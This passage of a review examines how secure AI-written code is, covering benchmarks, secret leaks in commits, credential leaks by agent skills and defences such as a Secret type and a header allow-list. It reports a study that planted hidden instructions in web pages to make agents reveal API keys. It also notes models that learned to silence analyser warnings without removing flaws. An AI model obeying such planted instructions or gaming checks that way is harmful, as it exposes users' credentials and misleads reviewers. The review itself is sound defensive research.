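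Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SecureVibeBench*, put agents in the position of the programmer who first introduced a vulnerability. To find the exact commit that introduced each one, the researchers picked out candidates from the project's history, then ran a program that triggers the flaw. They accepted a commit only if the flaw was absent just before it, present after it and absent again after the fix. This left 105 tasks from 41 C and C++ projects, all involving memory safety. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote working code for 49 tasks, and that code was also secure in 25 of them (23.8% of all 105 tasks).

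A solution failed the security check if it had the original flaw or if the static analyser Semgrep reported a new one. About half of the Semgrep warnings that the researchers checked by hand were harmless, so the scores are too low. The effect is small because only 4.9% of all solutions failed on a Semgrep warning alone.

*RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of context directly. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each wrote 105 functions taken from 30 Java repositories, working from descriptions. They then repeated the task with other code from the repository added to the prompt. One version added functions that resembled the description. Another used CodeQL to find and add the functions through which dangerous data would flow, the information a security reviewer would most want.

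The extra code sometimes made the programs work better but barely affected security. With one attempt, every model scored below 6% for working, secure code. These results are weak evidence about current agents. The models date from 2024 and 2025, the prompts had little room for context, and the best model wrote working code for only 16% of the tasks, so the security scores depend on a handful of programs. Log injection accounts for 59 of the 105 tasks and disclosure of sensitive information for only two, so the benchmark also provides very little evidence about logged secrets.

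### Scores for newer agents

Kadam tested thirteen current models for the October 2026 review and found that frontier agents wrote working but insecure code on about 40% of SusVibes tasks, compared with 45% for Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent in 2025. This share, called the functionality-security gap, can stay almost the same while security improves if functionality improves by a similar amount.

Kabanov's July 2026 study, which also used SusVibes tasks, suggests real improvement. Its range of 24% to 36% is about two to three times the best result in the original paper. The comparison is rough because Kabanov's tasks and setup differed.

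These agents can clearly find their way around a repository. By 1 September 2026, the leading system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding in real repositories. OpenAI stopped using that test in February 2026 because models had increasingly seen its contents in training, so the score probably overstates their ability. Even so, trouble reading large projects probably doesn't explain most of the insecure solutions. An agent asked only to make a feature work may have no reason to look for the code that makes the feature dangerous.

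### Secrets in public commits

Benchmarks use tasks that researchers selected, so they can't show how often problems occur in ordinary use. The most widely repeated figure from real projects is that 3.2% of AI-assisted commits expose secrets, compared with 1.5% of all commits. It comes from *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), which covers public GitHub commits in 2025 and was published by GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials.

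The 3.2% covers only one tool, Claude Code. GitGuardian identified its commits by a line in the commit message that names Claude as a co-author, but a person made each commit and may have written much of the code. If someone deleted that line or used a tool that doesn't add one, the commit counted only towards the 1.5%, so that figure also includes some AI-assisted code.

A detected secret is a hard-coded credential (CWE-798), such as an API key, a password or a private key, that appears in the committed text. GitGuardian's software identifies some keys by their format. For the others, it looks for random-looking strings and checks the surrounding text for signs that they are real credentials. User passwords that a program writes to its logs would not count, because they are not in its source code.

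The percentages also don't quite mean what they appear to mean. GitGuardian describes 1.5% as the share of commits containing a credential, but its totals give the same figure for something else:

```
28.65 million secrets / 1.94 billion commits = 1.48 secrets per 100 commits
```

If this is how GitGuardian calculated it, a commit with ten keys counted ten times, and fewer than 1.5% of commits contained a secret.

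The yearly figure for Claude Code is also hard to reconcile with the monthly ones. The monthly rate peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August, or 3.1%, and fell to 1.3% in December. A yearly average can't be higher than the highest month. It should in fact be well below the peak, because December alone had 2.16 million of the year's roughly 7.8 million Claude Code commits. Even if every other month had matched August, the average would have been

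```
(2.16 × 1.3% + 5.6 × 3.1%) / 7.76 ≈ 2.6%
```

GitGuardian does not explain the difference, but the monthly figures support its broader finding that Claude Code commits leaked more secrets than human ones for part of 2025. At the peak, the Claude Code rate was about 2.4 times the human rate, but by December the two were practically equal.

GitGuardian links the fall to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, and suggests that the model or the way people worked with it had improved. The model may have contributed, but the rate had started falling before its release. Use of Claude Code also grew from 22 commits in January to over two million in December, so most people using it at the end of the year had not been using it at the start.

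Several other differences could explain the higher rate earlier in the year. From April, Claude Code commits had about twice as many lines as human ones, so the rates per line may have been similar. People may choose an agent for projects that need more keys, such as a new application that connects to several AI services. Inexperienced programmers may be more likely to use an agent and to commit a key by mistake. GitGuardian reports that 54% of GitHub's active developers in 2025 had made their first commit that year. The comparison doesn't adjust for the type of project or the author's experience. GitGuardian cautions that the gap "should not be read as a simple tool failure", because developers control what they commit.

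GitGuardian found 34% more new secrets in 2025 than in 2024, but the number of public commits grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. AI may have increased the total number of leaks mainly by helping people produce more code.

### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* counts vulnerabilities that AI tools introduced into real software. Between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, it found 78, each with an entry in a public vulnerability database. One, in a program called Anchorr, let ordinary Discord users steal all of the application's secrets.

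The researchers start from a published vulnerability and find the commit that fixed it. They then use `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find the commit that introduced the vulnerability. If that commit has an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address, a language model checks whether the commit caused the vulnerability.

Tracing a flaw through a project's history is error-prone. SecureVibeBench used a similar method on older vulnerabilities and found candidate commits for 1,632 of them, but could confirm only 254 by running the code. Some of the others may have been correct but impossible to test. Vibe Security Radar relies on a language model for confirmation, and its developers acknowledge that the model can misjudge borderline cases.

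The count is more likely to be too low than too high. The researchers could trace a fix for only 24% of the 46,831 advisories they scanned, and many AI tools leave no signature. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the project, told The Register that the count was a lower bound and should not be read as a ratio. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, he gives the example of OpenClaw, an AI agent apparently written largely by vibe coding. It had more than 300 security advisories, but the team could confidently attribute only about 20 to AI because most traces of the tools had been removed.

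The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Increased use of the tools could explain the rise even if the code was no less secure than before. A single project can also have a large effect on such small numbers. For example, five of the ten most recent entries on 24 March were for OpenClaw. The tracker doesn't count AI-written code without vulnerabilities, so it can't show how often AI-written code is vulnerable or whether it is more vulnerable than code written by people.

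Following the same projects over time is a better way to deal with differences between them, because it controls for fixed ones such as subject or programming language. Kadam describes a study that tracked GitHub projects before and after they adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, and compared their changes with those in other projects over the same period. Development sped up for a while, but warnings from static analysis rose substantially and stayed higher. This design can't rule out that a team adopted Cursor just as it began a large, hurried expansion. Many of the warnings would also have concerned quality rather than security.

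### How agents leak secrets while they work

Agents also create a new route for logged secrets. Suppose an agent is investigating why the billing client's requests fail. It adds a line that prints the headers and runs the program, which prints this:

```
request failed: {'Authorization': 'Bearer 4f9c1e7a'}
```

This line goes into the context window, like the output of any other command, and the token goes back to the model with each later call. If the agent deletes the debug line before it finishes, a reviewer would see nothing wrong with the code, but the token would still be in the session record.

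Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, list where a secret can go after an agent has seen it: the conversation history, execution logs, the agent's long-term memory, error messages and generated code. For example, an agent could copy a working token into a test file, turning a logged secret into a hard-coded one. The researchers work for a company that makes a system for keeping credentials away from models, so they have a stake in the problem, but the route follows from how agents work.

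*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured leaks of this kind. A skill is a package that teaches an agent a task, usually with written instructions and some scripts. The researchers took a random sample of 17,022 skills from a public marketplace in February 2026. They searched the text and code for signs of credential handling, then ran 3,156 of the skills with Claude Code in an isolated environment. They planted fake credentials in that environment, each marked so that they could trace it, which most studies of generated code don't do.

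They ran each skill three times on a normal task and three times with a hidden instruction in the material it read, such as a web page telling the agent to output the API key. Three reviewers then examined the suspicious cases and confirmed leaks in 520 skills (3.1% of the sample), of which 437 were careless and 83 malicious.

The careless skills had 1,371 separate problems. Of these, 1,007 (73.5%) were in a category made up mainly of debug output, and 249 were hard-coded credentials. The debug category accounts for 59% of all 1,708 problems, including those in malicious skills. One skill for Google's office software used a single `console.log` call to print the user's access token and the refresh token used to obtain new ones.

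On a programmer's own computer, this might only have shown the tokens on the screen, but in a skill it puts them in the agent's context window. A malicious web page could then include instructions for the agent to reveal them.

The paper reports that 466 of the 520 skills leaked credentials during normal execution, but its own classification doesn't support this. It puts 237 of the careless skills in a group that leaked in at most one of the three normal runs but did leak when the researchers added a hidden instruction. For many skills, then, the agent had access to the credential but usually didn't leak it without a malicious instruction.

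The study also doesn't show whether AI or people wrote the faulty debug lines. The researchers found signs of AI assistance in the history of 72% of the skills with hard-coded credentials, and suggest that coding tools spread the habit. But they don't report how common those signs were among skills without leaks, so the figure doesn't establish a link between AI assistance and leaks.

Agents also need their own credentials. Many connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving models access to tools and data. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, 2,117 of which still worked when it found them. Some official setup guides tell users to put the key directly in the file, and a person or model that follows such a guide will repeat the mistake.

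### Comparison with human programmers

SusVibes and SecureVibeBench include only tasks on which a person had already written a vulnerability. Because the tasks were selected this way, the fact that agents failed only some of them doesn't show that agents write more secure code than people.

Suppose a programmer and a model each make a mistake in 10% of 1,000 situations, independently of each other. If researchers select the 100 situations where the programmer failed, the model will fail in about ten and look ten times safer, although the two are equally reliable. Selecting the situations where the model failed would make the programmer look safer instead.

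The same problem affects an early study by Asare and colleagues, who gave GitHub Copilot the code that came just before known human mistakes in C and C++ projects. According to Kadam, Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code more often than the fix, but less consistently than a human developer would. Its tendency to repeat the mistakes suggests that an early model was prone to error in the same situations as humans or had learned the same patterns. The comparison with human developers partly reflects how the researchers picked the cases, since a human had made the mistake in every one.

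SecureVibeBench allows a fairer comparison because its Semgrep check also works on the code that the human programmer wrote for the same task. When Chen, Huang and colleagues compared the agents' code with the project as it stood before the change, 4.9% of solutions worked and avoided the original flaw but triggered a new warning. When they compared it with the human version, the share fell by nearly half, to 2.6%. The agents still did somewhat worse than the human programmers, and many of these warnings were false alarms.

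*SWE-chat* (2026) collected real sessions with coding agents, ran Semgrep on each commit and counted the new warnings. Vibe-coded commits added 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines, commits that a person and an agent wrote together added 0.15, and commits by people alone added 0.12.

Because these rates are per line, larger commits can't explain the difference. AI assistance seems to add little risk when a person stays closely involved, and considerably more when the agent does nearly everything. But the choice between these ways of working probably depends on the project. Someone might vibe-code a quick web application, which has many places for Semgrep to find a weakness, and write a careful numerical library by hand. The people who work closely with an agent may also be more experienced programmers.

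### What users check

Human reviewers have to look for insecure code to catch it. Perry and colleagues found that participants with access to an early AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without it, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. This combination is worse than insecure code alone, because programmers who trust their code have less reason to check it.

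The experiment is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of code quality. Current models write much safer code on short tasks, and in GitGuardian's December 2025 figures, Claude Code and human commits leaked secrets at equal rates, a contrary result for one kind of mistake. The finding about trust may be less dated, since it concerns people as well as models. An agent that completes a feature and passes all the tests could easily inspire more confidence than an assistant that suggests a few lines at a time.

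More recent evidence on trust is indirect. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 75% of respondents used vibe coding and 90% of those users were satisfied with it. Satisfied users do not necessarily believe the code is secure, but they may see little need for a security review.

*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) found that users also seldom ask about security, based on 82,843 real conversations from 2023 and 2024 in which ChatGPT wrote code. About three quarters of the conversations used versions of GPT-3.5, and many people now use agents instead of a chat window. But Ouatiti and colleagues found a similar pattern in pull requests, only about 2% of which received any comment on logging. A log line that leaks a token can therefore get through the request, the tests and the review without anyone asking what it prints.

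## What reduces the vulnerabilities, and what that shows about their cause

A prompt that names specific risks reduces vulnerabilities more than a general reminder to write secure code. Retraining also helps, although several methods made code look safer partly by breaking it. Neither prompting nor retraining can reveal whether an object the model has never seen contains a password. For logged secrets, the most dependable remedy is to change the program so that logging a secret by mistake prints a masked value.

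Each remedy also tests an explanation for the vulnerabilities. If a model knows how to write secure code but doesn't apply that knowledge, reminders should help. If the cause is the training data, training on secure code should help. If the model lacks facts about the program, someone has to supply those facts or make them irrelevant. These tests are imperfect because a remedy can work for a different reason from the one it was meant to test.

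### Reminders

In *CIPHER*, Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how reminders affect the security of cryptographic code. They wrote 150 Python tasks in three versions each. The neutral version asked for production-ready code. The secure version added requirements, such as a fresh random value for every encrypted message, and the insecure version suggested a shortcut, such as switching off certificate checks "for compatibility". Seven models wrote five programs per prompt, and GPT-4o checked the programs against a list of 58 types of flaw. The table shows the percentage of programs with at least one flaw.

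| Model | Neutral prompt | Secure prompt | Insecure prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.2 | 88.2 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.7 | 78.5 | 77.9 |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 76.1 | 73.3 | 81.7 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 73.6 | 73.7 | 65.3 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 71.3 | 72.8 | 84.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8 | 64.0 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 53.7 | 51.3 | 62.9 |
| All seven | 74.2 | 71.7 | 76.9 |

The security requirements lowered the overall rate by only 2.5 points, although the models often avoided the flaw that the prompt mentioned. A model might use a fresh random value, for example, but leave out the check that detects tampering, so the program still counted as vulnerable.

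Suppose a program can have ten kinds of flaw, each with an independent 13% chance. About 75% of programs would then have at least one flaw (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75), and a reminder that eliminated one kind would lower that rate only to 71%. The small change in CIPHER is therefore weak evidence that the models failed to follow the instructions, but it does suggest that mentioning one risk doesn't make a model check for the others.

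The absolute rates are less certain. GPT-4o counted a missing security step as a flaw unless the prompt assigned that step to other code, but in a real program other code might handle the step even if the prompt doesn't mention it. A manual check of 210 programs agreed with GPT-4o about 86% of the time. Manolov and colleagues describe those 210 as 9.33% of the judged programs, but that is their share of the 2,250 programs written by one model, and all seven models together wrote 15,750. The list of flaws includes keys that leak through logs, exceptions or debug output, but the paper gives no separate rate for them.

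Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026) also found small effects in *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*. They gave 424 Python tasks to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B and varied the strictness of the system prompt (standing instructions that accompany the request). The basic version covered style and format. Others asked for secure code, and the strictest also warned that malicious users might reach the program. From the basic to the strictest version, the share of programs that Bandit or CodeQL flagged fell from 76.3% to 72.0% for GPT-4o and from 75.0% to 65.0% for Llama.

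Llama's ten-point improvement may not reflect safer code. With the strictest prompt, it produced no usable program for 99 more tasks than with the basic one, mostly because it refused, and Bandit flagged 103 fewer programs. The result would have been almost the same if Llama had refused tasks it previously solved insecurely and changed nothing else.

GPT-4o's code changed more than its overall rate suggests. High-severity warnings fell from 20.8% to 13.6% of Bandit's findings, while low-severity ones rose from 32.0% to 43.5%. Some tasks asked for an unsafe construct, such as Python's `eval`, which runs text as code. In a manual check of 15 tasks, GPT-4o replaced or removed such a construct in three with the basic prompt and in nine or ten with the security prompts. Bandit may still flag the repaired program, because it gives a low-severity warning to any program that imports `subprocess`,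 even as a safer replacement for `os.system`.

Xu and colleagues had found a much larger benefit from a general security instruction than Urmi and colleagues did, using tasks from the same dataset, CyberNative. Xu and colleagues tested newer models, which may explain some of the difference. Scoring probably explains more of it, because they used a classifier, while Urmi and colleagues counted a program as insecure if either analyser issued a single warning.

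A third study, *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026), reported much larger gains than CIPHER. It tested eight models on 1,350 pairs of prompts in nine languages. With the original prompts, every model's vulnerability rate was above 56%. Security guidance reduced the rate by between 37% (Qwen3-4B) and 45% (Claude Sonnet 4), though the paper doesn't specify whether these are relative reductions or percentage points.

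The published example helps explain the size of the effect. Its original prompt already includes the instruction to "ensure that the code is secure", and the longer one adds a list of risks specific to Python, beginning with command injection, so the comparison is between a general reminder and a detailed one. Some of the longer prompts also gave the model new facts or a different task. They included assumptions about where the code would run if the deployment was unclear, and a reworded request if the user had asked for something unsafe.

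The guidance was least effective when the requested function conflicted with security. In those tasks, up to 19% of the programs were secure with the original prompt but vulnerable with the guidance, and the net improvement was as low as 12 percentage points.

Prompts seem to help most when they list the relevant risks and the researchers score the code for those same risks. A general request adds little. It lowered the vulnerability rate by four points in Blain and Noiseux's test. Kadam found something similar with current models given one attempt per task. An instruction that named the quality to aim for lowered the share of working, secure code on CWEval by one to nine points for three of four models, and raised it by 11 points for the fourth, Gemma 4 31B.

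### Retraining on secure code

Early attempts at retraining used pairs of programs from before and after a security fix. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced SVEN, which trains a prefix, a short sequence of vectors placed ahead of the prompt, and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. The prefix works like an instruction, but it is made of numbers, which training can adjust more finely than words.

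He and Vechev trained one prefix for secure code and another for insecure code, using about 1,600 programs from GitHub. Where a fix had changed the code, training made each version more likely with its own prefix than with the other. Elsewhere, it kept the model's probabilities close to their original values so that the model could still write working code. In one training example, a function displays text from users, and the fix adds a call to `markupsafe.escape`, which stops a malicious script in that text from running.

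CodeGen, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, wrote secure code 59.1% of the time without a prefix, 92.3% with the secure prefix and 36.8% with the insecure one. The prefixes were about a thousandth of the model's size. An addition that small probably changed how often the model used solutions it had already learned, rather than teaching it secure programming from scratch.

He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, changed the model's parameters instead. Their method, SafeCoder, mixes ordinary example answers with pairs of secure and vulnerable programs for the same request. It adds two losses for each pair:

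```
L_secure     = − Σ_t m_t log p(token t of the secure program)
L_vulnerable = − Σ_t m_t log(1 − p(token t of the vulnerable program))
```

Here m_t is 1 for tokens that differ between the two programs and 0 for the rest. One pair generates an RSA key with `bits=2048` in the secure version and `bits=1024` in the vulnerable one. If each number is a single token and the model gives `2048` a probability of 0.2 and `1024` a probability of 0.8, the two losses are 1.61 each, or 3.22 in total. If training moves the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05, the total falls to 0.10. If 80% of similar files used 1,024 bits, the original probabilities would already minimise the next-token prediction loss, but training on SafeCoder's losses would keep lowering the probability of the insecure choice towards zero.

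In tests on six models, SafeCoder raised the share of secure programs from about 60% to about 90%, with little loss on tests of other abilities. But CodeQL both selected the training pairs and scored the results, so the models may partly have learned to avoid what CodeQL detects.

This method can't learn from `send` alone. The function has the same text in the health check and in the billing client, so no token differs, every m_t is 0 and both losses are 0. The training data would have to include the caller in the request and pair the leaking line with one that masks the secret. A model could then learn to mask headers for that kind of caller, but it would still need the caller in its context when it writes the code.

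### Security gained by breaking the program

Dai and colleagues tested whether SVEN, SafeCoder, CodeGuard+ and PromSec produced code that was both secure and functional. CodeGuard+ steers the choice of tokens during generation. PromSec checks each program with an external tool and rewrites the prompt until the tool finds no problems. The researchers applied the methods to seven models, mostly small open ones, and scored the same programs for both function and security.

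On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, every method except CodeGuard+ significantly reduced the share of programs that both worked and passed all three static analysers. With PromSec and GPT-3.5, for example, the share of programs with no Bandit warning rose from 75.4% to 84.7%, which would have looked like a success in a study that tested only security. But the share that worked fell from 50.8% to 31.7%, and the share that both worked and passed all three analysers fell from 32.2% to 24.5%.

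For DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, the table shows what happened to programs that had worked before the researchers applied each method.

| Method | Insecure programs that became secure but stopped working | Secure programs that stayed secure but stopped working |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 47% | 59% |
| SafeCoder | 14% | 28% |
| CodeGuard+ | 21% | 40% |
| PromSec | 43% | 70% |

Some of this loss would occur with any new attempt, because the comparison starts from programs that worked and a model doesn't succeed every time. But when the researchers read the insecure programs that had become secure but broken, the methods had often just deleted the dangerous code, in 60% of SafeCoder's failures and 92% of PromSec's. Deleting a logging line that leaks a token would also remove the leak, but hardly any functional tests would fail.

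*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, a January 2026 audit by Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, found that the gains from such methods weaken when someone rewords the prompt.

Newer methods seem to make code more secure with less loss of the ability to write working code. *SecPI* (2026) describes training reasoning models further on about 1,300 examples of written reasoning. The models then wrote more secure code even when the prompt did not mention security, and they were no worse at writing working code. QwQ 32B, the strongest of them before training, gained the most. This fits the idea that the training teaches a model to use knowledge it already has, since a more capable model probably has more to use.

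Kadam's October 2026 tests on two Gemma 4 models are less encouraging. Each method had four attempts per task, and only the program placed first by an analyser-based ranking was kept. For the 31-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning lowered the share of programs with a security warning from 35.6% to 27.7%. But the share of working, secure code on CWEval, which runs the programs, rose only from 55.4% to 56.2%. The model had been rewarded partly for producing code without analyser warnings, and it learned mainly to avoid those warnings.

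### Checks outside the model

A secret scanner, such as GitGuardian's, searches text for known key formats and random-looking strings. Scanners usually measure randomness as entropy in bits per character:

```
H = − Σ_c p_c log2 p_c
```

Here p_c is the share of the string's characters that are c. The token `4f9c1e7a` has eight different characters and an entropy of 3 bits. The word `password` repeats one letter, so its entropy is 2.75 bits. That difference is too small to tell a short token from a word, but a long random mix of letters and digits can exceed 5 bits, well above ordinary text.

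Pattern searches for secrets produce many false alarms. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset for which 761 search patterns had found 97,479 possible secrets in 818 repositories. Only 15,084 of these candidates were real. Given a few labelled examples and 200 characters of code around each candidate, GPT-4o found 95% of the real secrets, and 93% of the strings it flagged were real.

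Half the candidates in that test were real secrets, compared with about 15% in the original dataset. With the same error rates at that lower proportion, only about 72% of the flagged strings would be real. Even a perfect scanner would find nothing in `send` or the billing client, because neither contains the token. A scanner that searched the log file might recognise `Bearer 4f9c1e7a`, but only after the leak. Alice's password `hunter2` would be harder to detect because it fits no known format and isn't especially random.

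Taint analysis is a form of static analysis that can find the leak before the program runs. It marks a value as sensitive and follows everything computed from it. For logged secrets, it issues a warning if a marked value reaches a logging call. In the billing client, the route is

```
token → "Bearer " + token → headers → query → request.headers → logger.error
```

An analyser that follows this whole route will flag the billing client but not the health check, although both use the same `send`. But it needs the information that `token` is a secret, that `prepare` copies the headers into the request, and that the call leads into a function that may be in another file. If any of this is missing, it issues no warning. It would also miss Alice's password in the two-factor form unless someone had marked the `code` field as sensitive. And it might wrongly flag the line that logs only the length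 of the `Authorization` header, because the length is computed from a secret.

Dai and colleagues found that general-purpose analysers can miss most vulnerable programs. They checked a sample by hand and reported results for 42 programs, half of them vulnerable. Of the 21 vulnerable programs, CodeQL found two, Bandit three and Bearer nine. The language model Qwen2.5-72B found 20 but also flagged 18 of the 21 safe programs. It reported one program for leaking secrets into a log, although that program had no logging.

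Such checks also lack context about how the code will be used. Dai and colleagues describe a flaw that CodeQL missed, in which a function runs a shell script supplied by the user. The task had asked for a function that runs "the provided backup shell script". Whether this is a vulnerability depends on who can provide the script, and the function doesn't show that to CodeQL or a human reader.

### Giving the findings back to the model

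Yan and colleagues tested whether models could repair their code after CodeQL found a flaw. The models received either CodeQL's raw message or an explanation written by GPT-4o, with steps for fixing the problem. Both helped, and GPT-4o benefited most, reducing its rate of the targeted vulnerability by 7% to 16%, depending on the benchmark. The explanations worked better than the raw messages on two benchmarks but not consistently on the third, where tasks could trigger several weaknesses. Models could also write the explanations themselves, although the smaller ones had less consistent results.

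These repairs show that the models could often write a safe version once they knew where the flaw was. The repairs may not show how secure the programs became, because CodeQL both provided the feedback and scored the results.

Kadam's tests come closer to separating the two. In each round, the model received up to three warnings from a set of static analysers. The software kept a revision only if the tests in the prompt passed and the number of warnings fell. Kadam compared this with generating four programs and choosing the one with the fewest warnings. Each group of columns below shows results for one attempt, the best of four and the feedback loop.

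| Model | Programs with a security warning (%) | Working and secure on CWEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.7 / 31.2 / 13.8 | 74.9 / 78.2 / 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.9 / 37.8 / 16.1 | 45.0 / 48.1 / 53.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44.8 / 35.6 / 15.4 | 49.5 / 55.4 / 56.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48.7 / 38.3 / 16.5 | 47.3 / 50.4 / 52.7 |

The loop removed about two thirds of the warnings. On CWEval, the gains over a single attempt were five to eight points, within the margin of error for every model, and the gains over the best of four were even smaller. The columns come from different sets of tasks, which could explain part of the difference. But the tool that counted the warnings also used reports from the analysers in the loop. A model can stop an analyser's warnings without removing the flaw, or remove every flaw the analyser can detect and leave the rest.

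For logged secrets, the loop's usefulness depends on the warning. A taint analyser that traced the billing client's token could supply the exact fact the model was missing. A rule that flags every use of `request.headers` would give the same warning for the health check, so the model would still have to work out which program it was dealing with.

### A type that hides its value

A program can also handle secrets in a way that makes an ordinary logging line safe. The simplest tool is a type whose printed form never contains the value:

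```python
class Secret:
    def __init__(self, value):
        self._value = value

    def __repr__(self):
        return "[redacted]"

    __str__ = __repr__

    def reveal(self):
        return self._value
```

If the billing client loads its token with `token = Secret(load_token())`, then `logger.debug("token: %s", token)` writes `token: [redacted]`. The type also protects a secret inside a record, even if the developer who writes the logging line doesn't know it's there. If the API key in the earlier `Account` example is a `Secret`, the log receives `created Account(name='alice', api_key=[redacted])`.

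The type also turns some security mistakes into functional ones. `"Bearer " + token` now raises an error, because Python can't join a string to a `Secret`. Formatting the header as `f"Bearer {token}"` runs but sends `[redacted]` to the billing service, which rejects the request. A functional test can catch both. The programmer or model then has to write `token.reveal()`, which reviewers can easily search for.

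Unfortunately, this is also where the protection ends. The `requests` library accepts only text or bytes as header values, so the billing client has to build the header like this:

```python
headers={"Authorization": "Bearer " + token.reveal()}
```

The result is a plain string. When the request fails, the original line in `send` still logs `{'Authorization': 'Bearer 4f9c1e7a'}`.

### An allow-list for the log

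To protect that line, the program can list the headers whose values it may log and mask all the others:

```python
LOGGABLE = {"accept", "content-type", "user-agent"}

def loggable(headers):
    return {name: value if name.lower() in LOGGABLE else "[redacted]"
            for name, value in headers.items()}
```

The logging line in `send` becomes

```python
logger.error("request failed: %s", loggable(request.headers))
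```

A failed health check still logs `{'Accept': 'text/plain'}`, and the billing client now logs `{'Authorization': '[redacted]'}`. The header's name remains, so an engineer can see that the request included it. The earlier filter, which looked for `Authorization`, missed a key in an `X-Api-Key` header. The allow-list masks that key because the header isn't on the list, but it also masks harmless new headers until someone adds them.

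The author of `send` no longer needs to know who will call it, because the same line is safe in both programs as long as the values of the allowed headers are harmless. Other leaks still pass. Suppose the billing service expects the token in the web address instead of a header. When it rejects the request, `requests` raises an exception with this message:

```
401 Client Error: Unauthorized for url: https://billing.example/invoices?token=4f9c1e7a
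```

The function `send` passes the exception on, and a caller that logs it writes the full token to the log. The token is now part of a plain string, with no type or header name to identify it. The table shows which leaks each measure stops.

| What the program logs | `Secret` type | Header allow-list |
|---|---|---|
| The token variable | stopped | not covered |
| A record with a `Secret` field | stopped | not covered |
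| `request.headers`, through `loggable` | not stopped | stopped |
| A token inside the value of an allowed header | not stopped | not stopped |
| An exception that quotes an address containing the token | not stopped | not stopped |
| Alice's password in the `code` field | not stopped | not stopped |

A stricter design can close more of these gaps by logging only chosen fields for exceptions too, such as the status code and server name, and never the full message. But this works only if every logging call goes through the allow-list. One new line that prints `request.headers` directly brings the leak back, and a library may write its own log messages without using the list.

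Written instructions are a weak way to ensure this, since coding agents ignored most requests to add or change logging in Ouatiti and colleagues' study. An automated check that rejects direct logging calls would be more reliable. The best evidence for this approach comes from other weaknesses. For example, models usually checked signed tokens correctly in Python, where the library requires the code to name an algorithm. The studies above did not measure how much a `Secret` type or an allow-list reduces leaks in generated code.

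### Evidence about the cause

The results support the idea that models have security knowledge they don't use, but mainly for short tasks. Models often avoided a flaw when the prompt named it and repaired one when an analyser pointed it out, so they must have learned many of the repairs. In large repositories, naming the weakness helped Zhao and colleagues' agents much less, although they had access to all the code. They could have had the relevant knowledge and facts and still failed to work out how the knowledge applied to the facts.

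Training data also explains part of the problem, but models have seen good code as well as bad. The same CodeGen model wrote secure programs 36.8% or 92.3% of the time, depending on which small prefix the software added. It had evidently learned both kinds of solution, and training had set how often it used each by default. Activation steering also raised some models' scores without retraining them, which supports the same conclusion. Retraining can change the default, but an improvement after retraining doesn't show that the model previously didn't know how to write secure code.

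Of the three explanations, only a lack of facts accounts for the leak in `send` when the model sees no other code. A reminder or further training could at most make the model mask headers everywhere. The allow-list works because it doesn't depend on which program calls `send`. This doesn't prove that a lack of facts caused the leak, since the allow-list would also prevent it if the model had read the billing client and logged the token anyway.

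An experiment could separate these causes for logged secrets. Researchers would have a model write `send` with and without the billing client in its context window, and with and without a warning that headers can contain credentials. If adding the billing client alone stopped the leak, the model had lacked facts. If the leak stopped only when the researchers added the warning too, the model had the facts but wasn't applying what it had learned. If the leak continued with both, neither cause would fully explain that model's leak, and the developer would have to rely on retraining or on code that masks the token.
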